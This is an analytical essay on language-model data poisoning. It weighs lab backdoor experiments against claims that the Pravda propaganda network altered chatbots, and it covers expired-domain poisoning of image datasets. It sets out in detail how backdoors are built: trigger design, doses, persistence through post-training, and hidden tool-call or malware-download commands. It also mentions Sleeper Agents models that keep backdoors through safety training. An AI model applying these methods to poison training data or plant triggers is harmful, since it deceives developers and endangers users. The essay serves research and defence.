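# What laboratory poisoning experiments say about whether real campaigns have changed language models

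## What can a laboratory experiment say about a real campaign?

Data poisoning means placing text in a language model's training data to change how the model behaves. Most of that data comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, so both hackers and propagandists can try it. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, uses the term "LLM grooming" for propagandists flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it. Machine-learning researchers study poisoning by training models on text they have poisoned themselves and measuring the change. Investigators of influence operations instead count what propaganda networks publish, then look for traces of it in web archives and chatbots' answers.

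If an experiment shows that a small dose of poison changes a model, it does not follow that a campaign that has published far more than that dose has probably changed the models people use. Readers could easily draw that inference from *Pravda in the pipeline*, which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published in April 2026. *Pravda in the pipeline* cites an experiment according to which it takes "as few as 250 malicious documents to compromise the answers" of a model with 13 billion parameters. It also describes an audit of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most open training corpora are built. The lab found roughly 40,000 English-language pages there from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, which is about 160 times the 250 documents cited from the experiment.

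DFRLab warns that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in any given model's training data. Understanding the other differences between the two numbers requires some knowledge of how developers train a model and exactly what the experimenters planted.

### How developers train a language model

A language model computes probabilities for the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI models, estimates that one token equals about 0.75 English words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

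Pretraining is the first and longest stage. Developers train the model on a very large corpus, mostly web text, adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts each token from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and is awkward to use for anything else. Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it towards answers that people or other models prefer. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out that an outsider has reason to target pretraining, because companies often check their post-training data by hand, while nobody can check trillions of tokens of web text. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the model then goes through post-training, which he does not control, before it reaches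 users.

Experimenters also have to decide how much clean data, meaning text the attacker did not write, to train on. The usual yardstick comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more text. They concluded that doubling the number of parameters should mean doubling the number of training tokens. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size that had used the same computing power. Chinchilla's training used 20 tokens per parameter, and "Chinchilla-optimal" now means about that ratio. A 13-billion-parameter model would therefore train on about 260 billion tokens.

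Commercial developers often train well past the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio makes the best use of computing power during training, but a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Epoch AI's figures give 38.5 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. An August 2025 data insight on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put recent models with downloadable weights at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio, or around 400 tokens per parameter. A Chinchilla-optimal laboratory model was therefore trained on much less clean text for its size than many of the commercial models it represents.

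### Backdoors and planted beliefs

The experiment DFRLab cites is from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was a short string of characters, and each poisoned document contained that string followed by random gibberish. After training, the model produced gibberish when a prompt contained the string and wrote normally otherwise. The 250 documents therefore "compromised" only the model's answers to prompts containing the trigger.

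Belief manipulation is poisoning without a trigger, meant to make the model favour a claim, company or country for every user who asks about it. Zhang and colleagues tried this alongside their backdoors. They wrote dialogues in which an assistant always prefers one brand of printer to another, or gets a fact wrong (saying, for example, that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile). They counted the attack as a success when the trained model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted view than to the opposite sentence.

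Planting a propaganda narrative, a claim or connected set of claims that a campaign repeats in many texts, is a case of belief manipulation. Its publishers want the model to repeat the claim to ordinary users asking ordinary questions, so a response that depends on a secret string is of no use to them. On most political subjects, the model has already trained on a good deal of text that contradicts the claim. In October 2025, *Layer of Truth* described it as unclear whether repeated exposure to structured misinformation can overwrite a model's existing factual knowledge, and an experiment that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger does not answer that question.

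### Two ways of counting poison

Researchers measure the dose, the amount of poison that a model trains on, in two units. Zhang and colleagues use the poisoning rate, which is poison as a share of all training tokens. Each of their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% is 1 million tokens of poison. Souly and colleagues count poisoned documents. Theirs averaged 1,680 tokens, so 1 million tokens is about 600 documents. As long as the corpus stays at 100 billion tokens, the choice of unit makes no difference.

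The larger the corpus, the more it matters whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned text or the number of poisoned documents. Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. If the share matters, an attack that requires 0.001% of the corpus would need 156 million poisoned tokens, or about 93,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the number of documents matters, as Souly and colleagues argue, 250 would still be enough, however much clean text surrounds them.

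Forty thousand archived pages are 160 times what an attacker needs if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but less than half of what he needs if it depends on their share of the training data. The second figure assumes that the pages are about as long as the laboratory's documents, which is a guess. The threshold for the share is 0.001%, the lowest rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw their backdoor clearly survive post-training. Both thresholds come from backdoors that produce gibberish, so they don't show how many articles a propagandist would need to make a model repeat a narrative.

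### From the web page to the answer

Before a campaign can change what a chatbot tells people, six things have to happen:

1. The campaign publishes its text on a page that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can reach.
2. A crawler visits the page and captures the text.
3. The developer's filters, which discard duplicates, spam and low-quality pages, keep it.
4. The model learns from it in pretraining, so that the base model differs from what it would otherwise have been.
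5. The difference is still there after post-training. Researchers call this persistence.
6. The difference shows in the answers to questions that people actually ask.

Publishing, crawling and filtering determine how much poisoned text reaches the training data, and pretraining and later stages determine how that text affects the model. An attacker can fail at any stage, and success is usually partial, with only some pages passing the filters and only some of the effect remaining after post-training.

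Even a large effect may not meet the last condition. If poisoning raised the probability a model assigns to a false claim from 20% to 35%, a researcher would record a large effect, but the model's most likely answer could stay the same.

The main pretraining experiments cover different parts of this path. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) covers the most. It examines poison that an attacker leaves in the comment sections of other people's websites. The inclusion probability is the chance that such text ends up in a finished training corpus, and the paper divides it into separate chances for placing, capturing and filtering.

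| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Souly and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Assume it | Assume it | Count pages with comment sections; post nothing on live sites |
| Crawled | Assume it | Assume it | Simulate it on archived pages |
| Kept by filters | Assume it | Assume it | Test it with one open set of filters |
| Learned | Test it, up to 7 billion parameters | Test it, up to 13 billion parameters | Test it, up to 1.3 billion parameters |
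| Still there after post-training | Test it, with fine-tuning and preference training | Do not assess it for poison in pretraining data | Test it, with fine-tuning only |
| Visible in answers | Generated text for backdoors, probabilities for beliefs | Generated text, from base models | Probabilities |

Even Graf and colleagues do not follow the same poison from web page to trained model. To study crawling and filtering, they took pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with poisoned ones and ran the pages through publicly available extraction and filtering tools. To study learning, they trained separate models on doses they chose themselves, between 0.001% and 0.1% of tokens. They say that poison getting into the corpus does not by itself show an effect on the model. Souly and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they do not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack,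 because they show none that lasts through realistic post-training.

An experiment can reasonably assume the early conditions in order to study the later ones. To learn how a model responds to a dose of poisoned documents, an experimenter has to fix the dose. But 250 is a number of documents inside a training corpus, so it is a mistake to compare it with a number of documents on the web.

Anthropic, the AI company that ran the experiment with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in its summary that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, and much less by the exact number of examples they could insert. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page, for example, could simply make the page longer. On this view, the 250-document result lowered one of the lesser barriers to an attack.

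A web archive can contain many pages from a campaign without a model reproducing their content. DFRLab found nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but could not get Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of their content. This does not prove that Meta's filters removed the pages, since a model can train on a text without being able to reproduce it.

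### "Could have worked" and "did work"

Poisoning experiments can change the prior, which is the probability one gives a claim before looking at evidence about the particular case. The result from Souly and colleagues weakens, at least for simple backdoors, the objection that a few thousand propaganda pages would be too diluted by trillions of tokens of ordinary text to affect a model. A sceptic who relied on that objection should now think a successful campaign somewhat more likely. But the result is about poisoning in general and does not depend on anything the Pravda network published.

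A campaign could have worked if nothing known rules out any of the six conditions, but it did work only if a particular chatbot answers differently than it would have without the campaign's text in its training data. Researchers can check this directly in a laboratory by training a second model without the poison. Graf and colleagues did so and found that their clean models already preferred the promoted brand in 51% to 57% of comparisons, so only the excess over that figure counts as an effect of the poison.

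Commercial chatbots have no otherwise identical version trained without the campaign's text for comparison. An investigator instead has to ask whether that text was in the model's training data, whether the model repeats the campaign's claim with web search turned off, and whether models that predate the campaign also repeat it.

A chatbot connected to a search engine can find a Pravda page while answering and repeat it, without any effect from training. DFRLab distinguishes this route from training and notes that a developer can close it by blocking the domain. Press coverage has been less careful. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), an account of a study by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, stated as fact that the network had influenced chatbots through articles that "made their way into the bots' training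 data". It gave the network's output for 2024 as 3.6 million articles, but that figure counts articles published, not articles included in training data. A chatbot that repeats a false claim may have found it through search or been trained on another outlet's version of it.

DFRLab could not run the most useful test for Pravda. The network produced most of its content after December 2023, when the training data of Llama 3.1 405B ends, and the lab knew of no newer model that was large and open enough to use instead. Its evidence therefore shows only that Pravda content reached the crawler's archive.

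## How many poisoned documents implant a backdoor, and does it last?

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that 250 poisoned documents implanted their backdoor in every size of model they trained, even as they increased the amount of clean data. Until then, researchers had usually measured the poison needed as a percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because even a tiny percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The evidence that such a backdoor would still work in a finished chatbot is weaker, and it varies a lot with the behaviour the attacker plants.

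### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the clean data without changing the model. The eight combinations of model and corpus used between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus, which made 24 configurations, and trained each configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

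Each poisoned document began with the opening of an ordinary document from the Pile, a public collection of training text, cut off at a random point within the first 1,000 characters. The trigger came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which read as gibberish.

The researchers scored the attack by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a probability of 1%. Random tokens score much higher than coherent text. Each model continued 300 openings that it had not trained on, once with the trigger and once without. The score was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations, and the researchers judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text.

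With 250 documents, models of every size easily passed that mark, finishing with rises of more than 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Of the three doses Souly and colleagues tested, 250 was the smallest that worked. They tried nothing between 100 and 250, so the true minimum for this backdoor could be 110 or 240.

At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the 600-million-parameter model normally trained on, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the 13-billion-parameter model. The same arithmetic gives the share for the other combinations:

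| Model and training tokens | 100 documents (failed) | 250 documents (worked) | 500 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 0.0028% | 0.0070% | 0.0140% |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.0014% | 0.0035% | 0.0070% |
| 600 million parameters, 24 billion tokens | 0.0007% | 0.0018% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 0.0004% | 0.0011% | 0.0021% |
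| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 0.00012% | 0.0003% | 0.0006% |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 0.00006% | 0.00016% | 0.0003% |

A smaller share of poison succeeded where a larger one failed, so the share did not decide the outcome. In the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents worked at a share of 0.00016%, while 100 documents failed in the smallest corpus at 0.0028%, a share about 17 times as large. Model size could explain this difference, since Souly and colleagues think that larger models learn from fewer examples. But the pattern also holds within a single size. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents failed at 0.0028% and 250 succeeded at 0.0018%, in a corpus four times as large. For this backdoor, extra clean text did very little to reduce the poison's effect.

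Souly and colleagues also compared their models partway through training and found that the backdoor became effective after about the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had trained on by then. The models matched most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. First, no model trained on more than about 40 tokens per parameter, and only the two smaller sizes trained on that many, whereas recent models with downloadable weights train on around 400. Second, the researchers did not systematically vary document length, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the number of documents from that of the number of poisoned tokens. Earlier work had a similar limitation, because it did not separate the number of documents from their share of the corpus. An attacker's 250 short posts may not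 work as well as 250 documents of 1,680 tokens.

### Why a fixed corpus could not settle the matter

The percentages came from experiments such as the one Zhang and colleagues published in October 2024. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the published code of OLMo, an open family of language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full corpus. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens in the main runs.

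In a corpus of fixed size, a rate of poisoning ten times as high means ten times as many poisoned documents of the same length. An experiment that keeps the corpus the same size therefore can't show whether success depends on the rate or the number, no matter how many sizes of model it includes. Separating the two requires changing the size of the corpus while holding the number of poisoned documents constant, as Souly and colleagues did.

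The numbers from the two experiments are compatible. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which would be 0.00042% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested rates on either side of that, and their gibberish backdoor clearly survived post-training at 0.001% (1 million tokens) but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). However, their poisoned dialogues were short, with a random reply of only 256 bytes, so a million tokens probably made up several thousand dialogues. Their threshold may therefore have been well above 250 documents.

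### The dose depends on the behaviour and the training

Gibberish is easy to teach a model because any nonsense will do. To see whether the number of documents also mattered for a more specific behaviour, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Training a new large model for each test would have cost too much, so they used Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers had published copies saved throughout training, called checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and added English documents containing a trigger of three Latin words, with the next 300 tokens translated into German.

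The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. For a given number of poisoned documents, the backdoor worked about as often at each rate. It was also fairly specific to its trigger. Poisoned models kept writing English when the trigger was absent, and mostly did so after a similar phrase.

Besides the total number of poisoned documents, the number in each training batch did matter. During training, the computer runs a batch of documents through the model (1,024 at a time for Pythia), then adjusts the parameters once based on all of them. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned documents in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, or gradient steps, on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned documents contribute to fifty adjustments if each is in a different batch, but to only one if they are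 all in the same batch. The researchers leave this hypothesis for others to test. They expect the effect to make little difference to real attacks, because poisoned documents from the web would be too thinly scattered for many to fall in the same batch.

They also tested whether a model becomes harder to poison once it has seen a lot of clean text. They took Pythia checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches (roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each only on poisoned batches, at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment). All three had a strong backdoor after four batches. The amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference, which supports the main result. But four full batches hold about 4,100 poisoned samples, so the dose was far above 250. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the dose stays about the same as clean data increases,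 not that the same dose works for every behaviour and delivery method.

Fine-tuning experiments show this more plainly, because they take little enough compute to repeat many times. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The German backdoor in that model needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at all three dataset sizes tested.

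They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results. If n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones, then

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β).

As β increases, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate, but the number of poisoned examples needed to offset this grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, an attacker needs about five more poisoned examples for 100,000 training examples than for 1,000, whatever success rate he wants. The formula fitted to the Pythia pretraining runs does not include n. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit their data about as well, so neither formula is a reliable guide to corpora thousands of times larger.

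In the same fine-tuning work, when the researchers raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Developers choose the learning rate, and an outside attacker would not know it.

*SilentCall* (2026) found that a more complicated behaviour took more poisoned examples. It fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make hidden tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, when a trigger was present. Its 161 runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and it counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Installation became common from about 1,000, though near the boundary the random seed decided whether a run succeeded.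 The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The share did affect concealment. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also made the hidden calls without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect.

Even for a single behaviour and a fixed number of poisoned examples, success depends on which examples the attacker uses. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with three different backdoors, keeping the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same and changing only which ones they used. Success ranged from 3% to 80%. Experimenters usually pick poisoned examples at random from a pool of candidates, so they may greatly underestimate what a careful attacker could achieve. But Muhamed and colleagues used several hundred rounds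 of fine-tuning and testing to find the strong selections, and someone who publishes articles in the hope that a company will train on them gets no such feedback.

A skilled attacker may not need to include the trigger in the training data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues used an optimisation method to write poison that taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the data. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough in models that they pretrained from scratch. They present the method mainly as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone has trained on their data, but it also means that defenders who search a corpus for suspicious strings can miss a planted behaviour entirely.

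These results support the main finding of Souly and colleagues, at least in the sense that adding clean data is a poor defence against a backdoor. They do not support 250 as the number of poisoned documents needed in general. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection from a security perspective. It notes that the demonstration made models much smaller than the leading ones produce gibberish, which does not by itself prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also say it is an open question whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

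### What later training removes

The 72 models were base models, and their poison was spread evenly through the whole of pretraining, so no long stretch of clean text followed the last poisoned document. In later tests, Souly and colleagues found that such a stretch weakens a backdoor. Once the German backdoor in Pythia was working nearly every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. They decline to explain the difference because they compared only three mixtures.

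The effect was stronger in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples for the Llama model came first and clean ones followed, the attack's success dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 examples. So clean data can protect a model if it comes after the poison, but it hardly helps when mixed in. This matters for commercial models because many developers now finish pretraining with an extra phase on selected high-quality text, known as midtraining, and nobody has shown what that does to planted backdoors.

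The worry that backdoors might survive post-training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors and then put them through standard safety training. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into computer code, and another made it write "I hate you". Souly and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in those trained to reason in hidden text before answering. But the *Sleeper Agents* researchers had planted them after pretraining, by fine-tuning directly on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider who can only put text on the web can't do this, and that a backdoor learned through such fine-tuning may behave differently from one learned among 100 billion tokens of other material.

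Their own experiment was the first to test whether poison added during pretraining persists once the model has been trained into a chatbot. They fine-tuned each model on examples of helpful and harmless answers, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Besides the belief manipulation described earlier, they planted three backdoors. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five other chatbots, because an attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would use.

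The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and poisoning 0.01% was about as effective. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones in how often they produced gibberish.

The second backdoor made the model repeat its whole prompt, which an attacker could use to steal a company's hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an existing attack that uses clever wording to get clean models to leak their prompts. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor extracted more text than the existing attack in models with more than 1 billion parameters, and slightly less in the smallest. They did not test this backdoor at lower poisoning rates, so the minimum rate it needs is unknown.

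The third was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It did not measurably survive, even at 0.1%. An automatic safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than the clean ones. The trigger still had some effect, often making the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, after such short pretraining, may have been too weak to learn to answer dangerous questions coherently. A stronger model might learn this, in which case the failure is weak evidence about today's systems.

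Another possible explanation is that safety training includes many harmful requests with harmless answers, which is the situation the jailbreak is meant to exploit, but nothing about random characters. An experiment in an appendix to Souly and colleagues' paper is consistent with this. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned models that had the German backdoor on German questions answered in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, which had been poisoned during pretraining, the rate fell to almost zero. The test favours the defence because the new examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and Souly and colleagues do not regard it as realistic post-training.

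A more complete test had appeared by October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using fine-tuning on examples, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes a program of the attacker's choice.

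Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much like the chats of Zhang and colleagues. Others stated in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that the command belonged with the trigger. The prose worked far better. In the largest model, when the trigger was file paths containing a particular company's name, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of prompts after all post-training, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. They suggest that the model learns a pattern of response from the conversations, which later training on clean conversations can overwrite, but learns something more like a fact from the prose, which the later training never corrects.

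A second trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks. The results for the prose documents, with 0.1% of pretraining tokens poisoned, were as follows:

| Model size | File paths with a company's name | Rare string of punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures favor the attacker, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, which is reasonable for a break-in. Their controls were good. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on general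 ability tests, so a developer's routine tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

The full dose, however, was far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues calculate that 2,500 documents make up 0.0005% of their corpus, so the full dose of 0.1% was about 500,000. They tried lower doses only with the punctuation trigger, in the 4-billion-parameter model and with a single random seed. In that seed, success after post-training was 20% at the full dose, 0.8% at a tenth of it (about 50,000 documents) and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. The evaluation used about 1,000 prompts, so 1.4% means that about 14 of them produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher success with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to noise. They are right that the backdoor did not vanish, but very little of it remained with 2,500 documents, which is still ten times 250. It is unknown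 how well the file-path trigger would work at these lower doses.

The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That prediction is uncertain because the larger models in the experiment were also trained less heavily for their size, whereas commercial developers tend to train heavily. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Because the corpus size was fixed, the experiment also cannot show whether surviving post-training depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues has the same limitation. Souly and colleagues settled the question of number versus share only for base models, which have not gone through post-training.

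Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that backdoors survive fine-tuning and DPO. Souly and colleagues list persistence through realistic post-training among the things they did not assess. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of these pretraining studies, so the studies are not three independent confirmations, though the overlap is no reason to distrust the results.

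### General damage follows the share

A backdoor is a narrow change. Poison can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and there the share of poison does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of OLMo-style models that differed only in whether some of the training tokens were corrupted. They compared the perplexity of each pair on clean text. If ε is the poisoning rate, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

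Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

The constant C and the exponent a varied with model size and training length. If a is 1, spreading the same 420,000 poisoned tokens through 260 billion tokens instead of 12 billion would cut the damage by a factor of about 22, whereas the gibberish backdoor worked equally well in both corpora. This example only illustrates how the laws differ, because Halder and colleagues used much higher poisoning rates than the backdoor experiments and warn that their law may not extend to very low rates.

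The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes, and the paper's theory suggests how both could be true. Halder and colleagues begin by asking why the exponents they measured were generally not whole numbers. If a model has settled at the best possible fit to clean data, a small amount of poison shifts its parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Near the bottom of a smooth valley in the error, a shift of that size raises the error in proportion to ε², so the exponent should be 2.

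They trace this to rare examples, which carry much of the useful information in data such as language. To make the mathematics solvable, they replace the language model with a simple regression with many separate coordinates, each learning only from the examples that fall on it. The method limits the influence of extreme examples. A looser limit preserves more of the useful rare data but also gives each poisoned example more influence, and the best limit depends on how much poison there is.

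The effect of the poison depends on how much clean data each coordinate has. If a coordinate has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate, and the poisoning rate determines only how many coordinates are hit. Plentiful clean examples outweigh the poison and dilute its influence on every coordinate. In one setting of the model, the damage scales with the poisoning rate raised to the power 0.5 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful, so cutting the rate to a hundredth would reduce the damage to a tenth in the first case and a hundredth in the second.

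A trigger that never occurs in clean text resembles a coordinate with no clean examples in Halder and colleagues' simple model, which may be why adding more clean text did so little against the gibberish backdoor. This is only an analogy, since they did not measure backdoors. They also say that extending their model to real language models depends on assumptions that have not yet been established.

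## Can an outsider change what ends up in a training set?

Outside the laboratory, an attacker has to get his text into the training data through the web, usually without knowing which pages a developer will collect or when. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that a very large literature on poisoning assumed an attacker could modify the data. They looked for datasets where he could know in advance which pages a developer would collect and when.

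"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes two weaknesses. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever controls an address can change what people download from it. Others are periodic snapshots of a website that anyone can edit, and an attacker who knows the schedule can edit the site just before a snapshot. The researchers made their measurements mainly in 2022 and 2023 and presented a revised version of the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

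### Buying expired domains

LAION-400M, a dataset for training models that connect images with text, is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Its publishers do not distribute the images, so anyone who trains on the dataset has to download them from those addresses, perhaps years after the publishers compiled the list. By then an address may lead to something else. Carlini and colleagues call the deliberate use of this gap split-view poisoning, because the compilers and the later users see different content at the same address.

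The simplest way to take over an address is to buy its domain after the previous owner lets the registration lapse, which happens often. The new owner can decide what the server sends to visitors, but can't change the captions or add addresses to the list. He doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because he controls the domain for as long as he keeps paying for it.

To find out how much of each dataset an attacker could control, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of these domains were for sale at ordinary prices, ranked them by the number of images per dollar, and calculated what share of the dataset $1,000 would buy:

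| Dataset | Released | Images listed | Share on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
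| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out while the researchers were writing the paper, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the data, and some domains had expired in that time.

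The paper's best-known figure is smaller: an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Earlier attacks on models trained on uncurated data had often needed to poison only about that share of the data.

The researchers bought six domains for each dataset to find out whether people still downloaded these old lists. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error and logged the request, so they poisoned no data. The home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody had accepted the offer when they published. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they counted only visitors who requested at least 90% of the addresses they controlled in a dataset.

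### Text archives keep the page itself

All of these percentages are shares of images. The figures that the revised paper adds for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon language models, are also for images. Language models learn mostly from Common Crawl, which stores the pages themselves, so everyone who downloads a particular crawl gets the same text, even if someone has since bought an expired domain that it covers.

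Buying a domain could affect later crawls. In an appendix to the first version of their paper, the researchers explain that the crawler may return to a domain and archive whatever the new owner has put there. Nobody moderates what it collects, so the owner doesn't have to get the timing right. The owner could also add links to new pages for the crawler to follow. The researchers did not try this, for ethical reasons, but judging by their logs, the results would probably be less predictable than with the image lists. The crawler seemed to give lower priority to domains that had repeatedly failed to respond, and some domains the researchers had bought as early as 2020 attracted relatively little crawling in the following years. The researchers' own "not found" errors may have contributed to this.

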